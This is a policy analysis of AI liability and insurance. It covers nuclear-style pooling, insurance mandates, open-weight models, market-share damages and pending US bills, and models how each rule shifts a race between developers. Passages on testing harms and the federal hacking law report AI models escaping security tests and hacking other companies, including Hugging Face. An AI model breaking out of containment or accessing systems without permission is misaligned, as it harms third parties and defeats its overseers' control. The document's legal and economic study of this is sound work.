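OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the most any one company can buy. Even that ceiling comes from established industries such as airlines and nuclear power, where some companies combine several policies. Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested a few insurers might cover AI catastrophes up to several hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6–10% of the limit. He expects no insurer would cover much more than $500 million without government pressure.

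One reason is that claims could arrive together. An insurer can cover thousands of warehouses because they rarely burn down on the same day, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could harm many of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the industry couldn't afford one developer's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in a larger market, but he was warning about a shortage of cover.

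### Equal contributions from nuclear operators

Insurers were once just as reluctant to cover nuclear power plants, and utilities didn't want to build plants without cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators carry insurance and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their funds to form what is now American Nuclear Insurers. The industry later took over most of the government's share. CSIS notes that the Act now runs until 2065.

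Nuclear operators pay for accidents in two layers. Under the limits for 2024, a site with a large reactor carried $500 million of insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would owe up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of who caused it. With roughly a hundred reactors, the two layers came to about $16 billion.

The first layer takes some account of risk. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and it adds a surcharge if they find problems. Its ratings agree fairly well with those of the government's inspectors. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's best-known estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth.

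In the second layer, operators all owe the same amount per reactor. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion and there are 100 reactors. After the site's insurance pays $500 million, operators owe $95 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays the same per reactor as the safest operator in the country, though it may also have lost a very expensive plant.

With fewer members, each would contribute more. Suppose five AI developers agree to split the cost of any $20 billion harm equally. One has a 2% chance of causing it each year, and the other four have a 0.5% chance each. Their combined expected cost is $800 million a year, or $160 million each. The most dangerous developer pays $240 million less than the expected cost it creates, and each of the others pays $60 million more. If the most dangerous developer halved its risk, the group would save $200 million a year, but its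 own share would fall by only $40 million.

Equal contributions preserve the ranking, though they are unfair to careful developers. Each developer takes into account only a fifth of the harm it might cause, and its share is $4 billion, which even the rival in the contest could pay. Both firms' costs are then 1.2, both skip 20 units of safety work, and the leader's chance of winning is 60%. But with full liability for both, they would skip only 12 units. Friedman's version of shared liability, in which riskier developers pay more, would prevent part of this loss of safety work. Developers in a group of five would also have more reason to monitor each other, as he hopes they will, than developers in a group of 100.

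CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily. Reactors are few, their locations are known, and an accident happens in one place, but a faulty AI model could harm people through thousands of businesses at once. This is a serious obstacle to a fund that covers every business using AI, but a smaller one if only developers take part, since there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor operators.

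### One insurer for the leading developers

Trout proposes an insurance mandate that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon or disables critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The developer couldn't use a pure captive, and the insurer couldn't exclude the named harms.

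He contrasts this with a broad mandate that makes thousands of companies buy about $100 million of cover for many kinds of AI accidents. Insurers would compete for that business, exclude the worst harms if they could, and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. If the law allowed captive insurers, the largest developers would use them to insure themselves.

Ordinary insurers are unlikely to offer the narrow policy, so Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could return any surplus to them. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make existing insurers share the risk in a joint underwriting association, as the nuclear insurers do. He expects the association to cost developers more than a mutual and do less to improve safety.

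A developer in a race may neglect safety work because a rival is close behind, but an insurer that covers both loses money if either causes a catastrophe, regardless of which one wins. If the insurer requires better protection against model theft, both have to comply, because neither can legally operate without cover and there is no laxer insurer to turn to. This arrangement is much closer to a minimum standard than liability alone.

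A premium alone wouldn't set a minimum safety standard, as Trout accepts. A developer that expects to gain $1 billion by launching a month early will pay $200 million more for insurance. That minimum comes from the insurer's power to refuse cover and set conditions, so the mandate could be useful even though $2 billion of cover is too little to put the leading developer back in front.

The argument is weaker for a mutual than for an insurer with independent owners, because a mutual's owners would be the developers, who care very much which of them wins. A developer with influence over the mutual's rules might support a safety test that it had passed and its rivals hadn't. Even an independent insurer might not want the standard to rise. If courts judge negligence by what the industry normally does, better practice at one client makes the others look careless, so Trout expects insurers to bring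 the worst clients up to the usual level without necessarily raising that level. He therefore thinks strict liability would work better with insurance.

A mandate could also help Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurance could reward safer AI as it once rewarded safer buildings. The article discloses their connection to the company. Still, Trout prefers a non-profit mutual that would keep most of the largest policies for itself.

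### The experience of cyber insurance

In 2012, the US government held a meeting on how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would discover which precautions worked and charge careful companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that insurers mostly didn't do this and are even less likely to do it for AI.

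Cyber insurers usually rely on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have a few old accounts without it. Checking a company's security properly would take experts and annoy customers, who might switch to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its security pays about the same as before.

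In an AI race, this kind of pricing would favour a reckless developer with few sales. Suppose an insurer charged 0.1% of revenue. A careful developer with $60 billion in annual sales would pay $60 million, while a reckless one with $1 billion would pay $1 million. The reckless developer could be testing a more dangerous model internally, which would not raise its premium because the model earns no revenue.

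Cyber insurers also had poor data. Companies often kept attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Lawyers made the data worse by discouraging investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case victims used the records in court. An AI insurer might similarly help its clients win lawsuits without making their models safer. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require tests, audits and incident reports.

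Insurers have had some successes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can require such a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Trout adds that cyber insurers have generally charged enough overall. In 2017, when two huge attacks spread around the world, claims came to only 32% of premiums. But an insurer can collect the right total while charging every client the wrong amount, and the effect on the race depends on the individual amounts.

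His narrow mandate would avoid some of the problems. A single insurer with a handful of very large clients could afford engineers and wouldn't lose business by asking hard questions, which is how the nuclear insurer operates. It is much less certain that anyone can inspect an AI model as reliably as a reactor. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the insurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers couldn't properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restricted access to them. A mandate could force developers to give access, but the insurer would still have to know which tests predict a catastrophe.

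The premium wouldn't need to be very accurate to preserve the ranking in the two-firm contest. If it reflected just over a sixth of the risk that the rival passes to its insurer, the leader would be ahead again. A premium based only on revenue wouldn't meet even this threshold, because it wouldn't change with the rival's safety work.

### Larger harms and minimum assets

In his forthcoming article *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, Weil puts more weight than Trout does on developers' inability to pay. He proposes compulsory insurance that pays only after a developer has used up its own assets. The developer would still have as much of its own money at risk as before, and the insurer would monitor the liability that the developer couldn't pay. If the premium follows risk, this matches the policy that restores the leader's 60% chance in the contest.

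Insurance would still leave much of the danger uncovered. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. But more insurance would allow the punitive damages he proposes for near misses to cover larger harms. If there were ten near misses per catastrophe, raising the amount a developer could pay from $300 million to $20 billion would raise the largest harm those damages could cover from $3 billion to $200 billion.

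The government could also insure risks that private insurers can't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) suggests that it charge developers a fee that rises with their risk. Experts, including some from the developers, would estimate the risk under a scoring system meant to reward honest answers. The fee could make developers take into account a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for, as long as the estimates distinguished one developer from another. Governments have a poor record of pricing risk. The federal government has struggled to charge the right premiums for flood insurance, and it hardly tries to do so in its terrorism insurance scheme.

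A minimum asset requirement would be simpler than insurance, because nobody would need to judge how safe each developer was. But the rival in the contest would have to raise another $16 billion to match the leader, whereas an insurer would charge it much less each year. According to Trout's summary of Shavell's 2005 comparison of the two policies and a later paper by Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh, asset requirements may be better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may be better when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. AI developers control both, since they can test a model to make an accident less likely, and limit who uses it or prepare to shut it down to reduce the damage.

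## How differences in risk and reach change what each developer pays

Developers with the same assets and insurance would still pay different amounts under equal liability, because some cause more harm than others. Supporters of liability want this. A developer loses its place in the ranking for a good reason if its models are more dangerous, but not if it was unlucky, famous or easy to sue.

These cases can look identical in the contest between the two firms with abilities of 3 and 2. Suppose liability adds 3 to the leader's cost per unit of skipped safety work and 1 to its rival's. Their costs rise from 1 each to 4 and 2, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 60% to 43%. If the leader's model causes three times as much harm per unit skipped, the rule is working. But the costs and the leader's chance would be the same if both firms caused harm worth 3 per unit and victims of the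 rival could identify it only a third of the time. The leader's chance would then fall because most of the rival's victims don't know whom to sue.

The cases differ in who would lead if each developer paid for exactly the harm it caused. If the leader is three times as dangerous as its rival, the rival would still be ahead. If they are equally dangerous, each would face a cost of 4 and the leader would keep its 60%.

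Two developers that each have a 1% risk of causing $20 billion in harm have the same expected liability and the same reason to be careful. If by bad luck only one of them has the accident, it loses $20 billion and perhaps its place in the ranking, even though the other was no more careful. Insurance would remove most of this difference if developers could buy enough of it.

### More users and stronger models

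A developer with more users has more chances to hurt someone. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice causes an expected $1 of harm per user each year, and each user pays $20. A developer with 100 million users expects to owe $100 million on revenue of $2 billion. One with 10 million users expects to owe $10 million on revenue of $200 million, so both would pay 5% of their revenue.

The ranking can still change, because the leader, as the larger developer, faces ten times as much liability whenever it skips a test. If liability adds 1 per unit to the leader's cost and 0.1 to its rival's, the leader's chance of winning falls to 45%. The difference in liability reflects a real difference in risk, since the leader's haste endangers ten times as many people. The leader's lower chance of winning is still a problem for anyone who tells it that it will keep its lead under equal liability.

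Liability is no longer proportional to revenue when some developers earn much less per use than others. The clearest case is open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. In June 2026 they handled 29% of the tokens, or short pieces of text, that passed through the cloud company Vercel, but accounted for less than 4% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's models handled 32% and accounted for 61% of the spending. If harm were proportional to the number of tokens, the open-weight models would cause at least 13 times as much harm per dollar spent as Anthropic's.

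According to MIT Sloan, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found a similar gap on OpenRouter, a site that gives users access to many models and handles about 1% of the world's spending on running them. From May to September 2025, closed models, which developers keep on their own or rented computers, accounted for close to 80% of the tokens processed on the site and nearly 96% of the revenue.

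Tokens are a crude measure of harm, though. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that customers tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. One mistake in a bank's software could do more harm than thousands of mistakes in amateur fiction, so the gap in harm per dollar may be smaller than the gap in tokens.

A stronger model can also do kinds of damage that weaker ones can't. If only the leader's model can break into a well-protected hospital network, only the leader can owe damages for such an attack, however few customers it has. By the time its rival's model can do the same, hospitals may have fixed the flaws. The leader pays more because its release was more dangerous, which gives every developer a reason to let someone else release first.

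### Harm during testing

A model can do damage before it earns any money. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies reconsidered whether to run security tests online after models from at least three firms got out of their tests. Several of these models entered other companies' systems. The size of such a harm doesn't depend on the developer's sales, so a start-up testing its first model could face the same claim as a developer with $60 billion in revenue.

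Liability for these accidents gives developers a reason to contain their tests better, but it might also lead them to test less, because a developer that often checks whether its models can hack has more chances of an accident than one that never checks. Suppose a month of testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm after release and cause $10 million of expected harm during the tests. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused would reduce its expected liability by $90 million by testing. But if victims could trace only 5% of the harm from the released model and all of the harm from the tests, testing would remove $5 million of expected liability and add $10 million. The developer would then save money by skipping the tests, unless it could cheaply isolate them from the internet.

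Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks applies to these accidents too. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta announced its own accident. A developer that never searches its records may have had more accidents and still avoid being sued, and it could move up the ranking as a result without being safer.

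Some plaintiffs want a court order instead of money. In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over one of the testing accidents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to forbid OpenAI from accessing computers without permission, and that its founder hopes this would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. But a court order binds only the company it names. If OpenAI had to spend six weeks on containment while its rivals carried on, the order would affect the race in the same way as a restraint that one developer adopts alone.

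California no longer lets defendants escape liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. But Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Open-weight models

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer. The developer may earn nothing from that copy. Developers of closed models instead charge for use, sell subscriptions and take fees for customizing a model, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*.

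Suppose AI use causes an expected 10 cents of harm per million tokens. A closed developer that charges $2 per million tokens could cover this by raising its price by 5%. The developer of an open-weight model could owe the same 10 cents for use that earned it nothing. It would have to pay out of other income, charge for downloads, or stop publishing its weights.

The developer of an open model also can't limit the damage after release. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, correct its behaviour and suspend dangerous users. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do this, and users can easily remove the safeguards. If a serious flaw comes to light after two months, the developer of a closed model can fix it for everyone, while downloaded copies of an open model may go on causing harm for two years, which would be 12 times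 as much harm at the same monthly rate. Heavier liability for the open release would reflect a real difference in risk.

However, open release also has benefits that the developer isn't paid for. For example, independent researchers can study how an open model works internally, which they usually can't do with a closed one. Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability can keep useful models off the market therefore applies here too.

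In practice, the developer of an open-weight model may pay too little. If criminals use a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was. The developer of a closed model can log how people use it, and victims can use those records in court. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation can reward the riskier kind of release. Suppose an open release would cause $120 million of expected harm and victims could trace 5% of it, while a closed release would cause $10 million and victims could trace 90%. The developer would expect to pay $6 million for the open release and $9 million for the closed one.

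Ramakrishnan thinks negligence offsets this a little, because a court could find a developer careless for choosing a riskier release without a good reason. Strict liability has no similar effect. Under either rule, though, victims first have to link the harm to the developer.

### Who is easiest to sue

Some products leave better evidence than others. If a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves, their family may find the whole conversation on a phone, but if a model helps a thief write a convincing email, the victim may see only the email. So two developers could cause the same amount of harm and pay very different amounts because one sells a chatbot and the other sells a writing tool.

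Users who cause harm can be harder to find than the developer. Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* describes a lawsuit against xAI by a woman who says its chatbot altered photographs to create sexually explicit images of her. She sued the company but not the users who requested them, whom the lawsuit doesn't identify. If they had used an open-weight model at home, she might not have been able to identify a developer either.

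A developer's fame probably also affects how much it pays. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The number of lawsuits alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors, has more users, or is better known to lawyers. If a developer had ten times as many users as its rival and lost ten times as much in court, the difference could be fair. If it lost thirty times as much while its model was no more dangerous per user, it would pay three times as much for the same harm. In the contest, a difference of that size was enough to put the rival ahead.

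### Passing liability on to customers

A developer that loses in court may be able to recover the damages from companies that build products on its model, if they have agreed to reimburse it through an indemnity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such contracts divide the loss only between the companies. The person who was hurt can still sue the developer, which must pay the whole sum if its customer has no money.

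Indemnities could change the ranking if only some developers could demand them. Suppose full liability gives both firms in the contest a cost of 2. If the leader can make its customers bear all its liability without lowering its price, its cost returns to 1 and its chance of winning rises from 60% to 75%. The leader gains this advantage because it has bargaining power, not because it is safer. But if customers know how dangerous the model is, they will pay less for it as the leader skips more safety work, and the leader's cost will rise back towards 2.

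Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of bargaining. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, does some safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. Its cost per sale, before the fee, is

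*a* + *b*/*n*^*β*,

where *n* is the total amount of effective safety training and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. Everything else, including accidents that no training could prevent, is in *a*.

At first, only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer still does some safety training, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But the developer may do too little, since the agencies keep part of the benefit.

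Tsoy then makes the developer liable. If this only moves existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer raises its fees, and safety training and everyone's profits stay the same. New liability, for harm that neither side paid for before, means each unit of training saves more money, but it also makes the business less profitable, so the agencies sell less and have less reason to invest.

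The result depends on the margin, which is the most any customer would pay for the product minus the costs that training can't reduce. In Tsoy's approximation, safety training rises and falls with

margin × *b*.

Suppose the margin is 0.8 and *b* is 0.02, so the product is 0.016. New liability that raises *b* to 0.03 increases the product to 0.024. If *β* is 1 and the agencies do some of the training themselves, total training then rises by 22%. But if the liability also adds 0.4 to the costs that training can't reduce, the margin drops to 0.4. The product then falls from 0.016 to 0.012, and total training falls by 13%.

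Equal liability would therefore do the most good where victims now receive nothing and developers can prevent the harm. If a travel agency already pays for its chatbot's bad advice, making the developer pay instead may only raise the agency's fee. Tsoy's model has identical agencies and only one developer, so it can't show which developer would lead, and it leaves out catastrophes. An extension of the model suggests that agencies using an open-weight model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because no developer would do extra training on behalf of them all.

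Customers who bear the liability may use a model less before its developer makes it safer. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) studies doctors who are liable if they choose the wrong treatment after relying on an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As liability rises, the doctors at first use the tool less for those patients. The developer invests in making it more accurate for them only when liability exceeds a certain level.

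A developer could also pass liability on by raising its prices. Comparing different models, *State of AI* finds that a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. But the expensive models are often better, so a developer that raised its price alone could lose many more customers than this figure implies. It would risk losing fewer if equal liability made its competitors raise their prices too.

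### Dividing harm that nobody can trace

Sometimes victims know that one of several companies hurt them but can't prove which. This happened with DES, a drug given to pregnant women. It injured some of their children, who discovered the harm only years later. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed victims to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A court could instead divide the damages equally.

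Charreire and Langlais (2020), in *Should environment be a concern for competition policy*, compare splitting damages equally with splitting them by market share. In their model, identical firms pollute together and are strictly liable. The total harm is *hQ*², where *Q* is the industry's output and *h* falls as the firms take more care. If *n* firms each produce *q* and split the damages equally, one more unit of output adds 2*hq* to a firm's expected bill. If they pay by market share, it adds (*n* + 1)*hq*, because a firm that sells more also pays a larger share of the damages. With five firms, the increase is three times as large as under equal shares. Firms therefore produce less when they pay by market share, and they also take less care.

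Splitting damages equally or by market share gives firms too little reason to be careful, as equal contributions do among nuclear operators. Charreire and Langlais find that courts can correct this by multiplying the damages by the number of firms. With that correction, new competitors increase both total output and total care under equal shares, but can reduce both under market shares.

Because these firms are identical, the model doesn't show which method is harder on a small firm. Suppose a leader sells $8 billion a year, its rival sells $2 billion, and untraceable harm comes to $1 billion. The last column of the table gives the leader's chance of winning the contest if each unit of skipped safety work adds expected harm of 1, whichever firm skips it.

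| Division of damages | Leader pays | Rival pays | Leader's payment as a share of its sales | Rival's payment as a share of its sales | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $500 million | $500 million | 6.25% | 25% | 60% |
| Market shares | $800 million | $200 million | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Equal shares are much harder on the smaller firm, but they keep the odds of winning the same. Each firm pays half of the harm it adds, so both have a cost of 1.5. Market shares look fairer to the smaller firm, which pays only a fifth of the harm it adds and leaves the rest to the leader. The leader pays four fifths of the harm it adds itself. The leader's cost is then 1.8 and the smaller firm's is 1.2, which makes the race a tie.

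American courts are unlikely to use market shares to divide liability for AI soon. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, explains that courts have restricted the method to interchangeable products, and most products differ in how dangerous they are. AI models also differ in this way. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a law firm's survey, lists recent refusals to extend the method, including a 2025 decision by a federal court in California about corner guards for shelves. But Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks the method could be useful for AI.

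Courts could instead adjust market shares for how dangerous each model is, as in a rule by Daughety and Reinganum that Charreire and Langlais describe. If the rival's model caused twice as much harm per dollar of sales, its $2 billion in sales would count as $4 billion, and it would pay a third of the damages instead of a fifth. It could then lower its share by making its model safer. But the court would have to know how dangerous each model was. When victims can't tell whose model hurt them, most of the evidence for this would have to come from safety tests or from the developers.

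## Whether the law reaches every competitor

Equal liability can keep developers' ranking the same only if the law covers every developer with a real chance of leading. Congress has passed no liability law for AI, so American developers are mainly subject to the tort law of fifty states. All the bills that would change this treat some developers differently from others, and none fully reaches a foreign developer that gives its model away.

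### Fifty versions of tort law

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take too much of a medicine, and the patient does so despite the warning on the bottle. The injury costs $1 million, and a jury puts 90% of the blame on the careless developer and 10% on the patient. The patient would recover $900,000 in California but nothing in Virginia, where people generally can't recover for negligence if their own carelessness contributed to the injury. Virginia also lacks California's strict liability for defective products.

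It is also unclear when AI counts as a product. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures by the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says courts reach "inconsistent results" when they apply product liability to software and AI.

Differences between state laws affect victims more than they affect the developers' ranking, because the leading developers sell nationwide. Suppose half of a developer's users live in states where victims recover all their losses, and half live in states where victims recover 30%. If losses are spread evenly among users, the developer would pay for 65% of them, and so would any rival whose users were divided between the states in the same way. State law would favour one developer over another only if more of its users lived in states where victims recover less.

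Federal law also has gaps. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). In one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone, and a former Justice Department official told Johnson that he wouldn't consider charges under the law as it stands.

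Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked someone could plead ignorance, because the whole industry now knows it can happen. If courts agreed, a developer whose agents had never hacked anyone before would have no better excuse than one with several known incidents.

The Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better, but that few precedents establish who must pay for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that no one could be liable under current law, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

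### The main proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act*, another model bill for the states, would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes. In the U.S. Senate, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley sponsored the *AI LEAD Act*, which would apply product liability principles to every kind of AI. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the Senate bill borrows partly from a model law from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council.

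Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The same month, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. According to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), that bill would set separate tests for the companies that build AI agents and those that operate them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability.

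| Proposal | Developers covered | Harms covered | Does care protect the developer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Those that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have a model capable of catastrophe | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of infrastructure | No | Model bill, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | All | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, severe distress | Not if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous | Senate bill, 2025 |
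| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm that their agents cause | No | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | Yes, if the developer had reasonable safeguards | Senate proposal, October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Those that have used more than 10²⁶ operations, or over $100 million of computing, to train a model | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from certain weapons or autonomous crimes | Publishing and following safety documents does, unless the developer was reckless or intended the harm | Introduced February 2026 |

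Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats then take control of both houses, and Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) notes that any such bill is unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

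The ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act and SB 3444 don't require developers to carry insurance, so under all three a poor developer would still have less to lose than a rich one. Under the ARCH Act, a parent company that manages a developer's work on its models from day to day counts as a developer itself, so it couldn't protect its money by putting the work into a subsidiary with few assets. It could still do so if it left the daily management to the subsidiary.

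Criminal penalties could also expose developers more equally. 葉 reports that Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences if their products cause damage. The head of a start-up with $4 billion has as much reason to fear prison as the head of a company with $200 billion. But a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than civil liability, so the threat might seem remote to both.

### How the bills treat developers differently

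A computing threshold exempts small developers from a rule meant for large ones, but it can also exempt one of two close rivals. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its rival uses better methods to build an equally dangerous model with 0.8 × 10²⁶. Under the ARCH Act, only the first developer would be strictly liable. In the two-firm contest, a liability cost of 1 per unit on the leader alone would cut its chance of winning from 60% to 43%.

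A company that has ever crossed the threshold is liable for all its models that could cause a catastrophe, including ones it trained with much less computing power. A newcomer could release the same smaller model without being covered.

The definition of a catastrophe creates another difference, because the ARCH Act adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause in a year. Suppose chatbots cause one death per million users a year. A developer with 120 million users would cause 120 deaths and be strictly liable for them. A rival with 12 million users would cause 12 deaths, and its victims would have to rely on other laws. So a larger developer could face a stricter rule without being any more dangerous per user.

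The AI LEAD Act avoids these problems by having no size threshold, but it would apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law. A developer can't go back and make an old model safer. An established company might have to pay for years of past accidents, while a new one would have none.

It may not cover testing accidents either. A victim who blames a model's design must show that a safer design was possible when the developer sold or distributed the product, and a model that escapes from a test may not have been sold or distributed yet. The AI Agent Accountability Act fits these cases better if the model hacks someone, since a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards. Developers with stronger models would find it harder to claim that they didn't know.

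Fixed fines are also unequal, because they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn that combines product liability with compulsory federal testing. An advanced developer that refused the tests could be fined at least $1 million a day. At that rate, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company that sells $60 billion a year and 36.5% for one that sells $1 billion. The larger company might choose to pay the fines rather than take the tests.

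### The Illinois safe harbour

SB 3444 offers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, to a developer that publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follows it before releasing the model, and publishes a report on its test results. The plan has to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill sets no minimum standard for how safe the model must be. A developer could therefore publish a weak plan, follow it, and avoid liability for carelessness that leads to the harms the bill covers.

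If every developer in the race qualified for protection from liability, the ranking and the amount of safety work would be the same as without liability. But if only the leader qualified, and liability raised the other firm's cost in the two-firm contest from 1 to 2, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 60% to 75%.

The paperwork probably wouldn't keep many developers out of the safe harbour, since only those that have trained a very large model are eligible. The bill is harder on a developer just below the threshold, which would remain liable under ordinary tort law if its smaller model caused the same disaster, while its larger competitors were protected.

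Established developers have a further advantage. They need no new plan or report for a model that they don't expect to differ materially from one they have already evaluated in a similar way. They can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a US federal agency test their models, if they already have a similar plan. The first option requires little extra from a company that has already accepted those requirements, and the second requires an agency's agreement.

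### Released weights

The bills also differ over open-weight models. The ARCH Act makes the developer of such a model strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one involving a modified copy. If courts read this as a limit on liability, open developers would have an advantage over closed ones, which would have no five-year cutoff and couldn't argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

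Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it didn't authorize or reasonably anticipate and that alters the product's purpose or use. The companion bill has a similar exception for unforeseeable changes, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026). A developer would struggle to argue that it didn't anticipate the removal of a model's safeguards, but it could argue this more plausibly about an elaborate change by a terrorist group.

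Existing law may expose open developers to less liability than closed ones. LawAI warns that courts may treat a criminal's misuse or alteration of a model as breaking the link between the developer and the harm. SB 3444 would also require less of open developers, because a developer has to explain how it will monitor a model only to the extent that it deploys the model itself. A company that only published its model's weights could qualify with a shorter plan.

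### Federal limits on state law

Congress could make liability more equal by replacing state laws with one national rule, but it could also remove state laws without replacing them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would block state laws about AI development for three years. Hujber notes that the draft would leave in place common-law remedies and state laws on the use of AI.

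A victim could therefore still sue for negligence. The federal law might block a state version of the ARCH Act, because such a statute would apply specifically to the development of powerful models. But a state court could decide without a statute that developing such models is abnormally dangerous, and its ruling would be common law. The federal law might then block a strict liability rule passed by one state's legislature but not the same rule adopted by another state's court.

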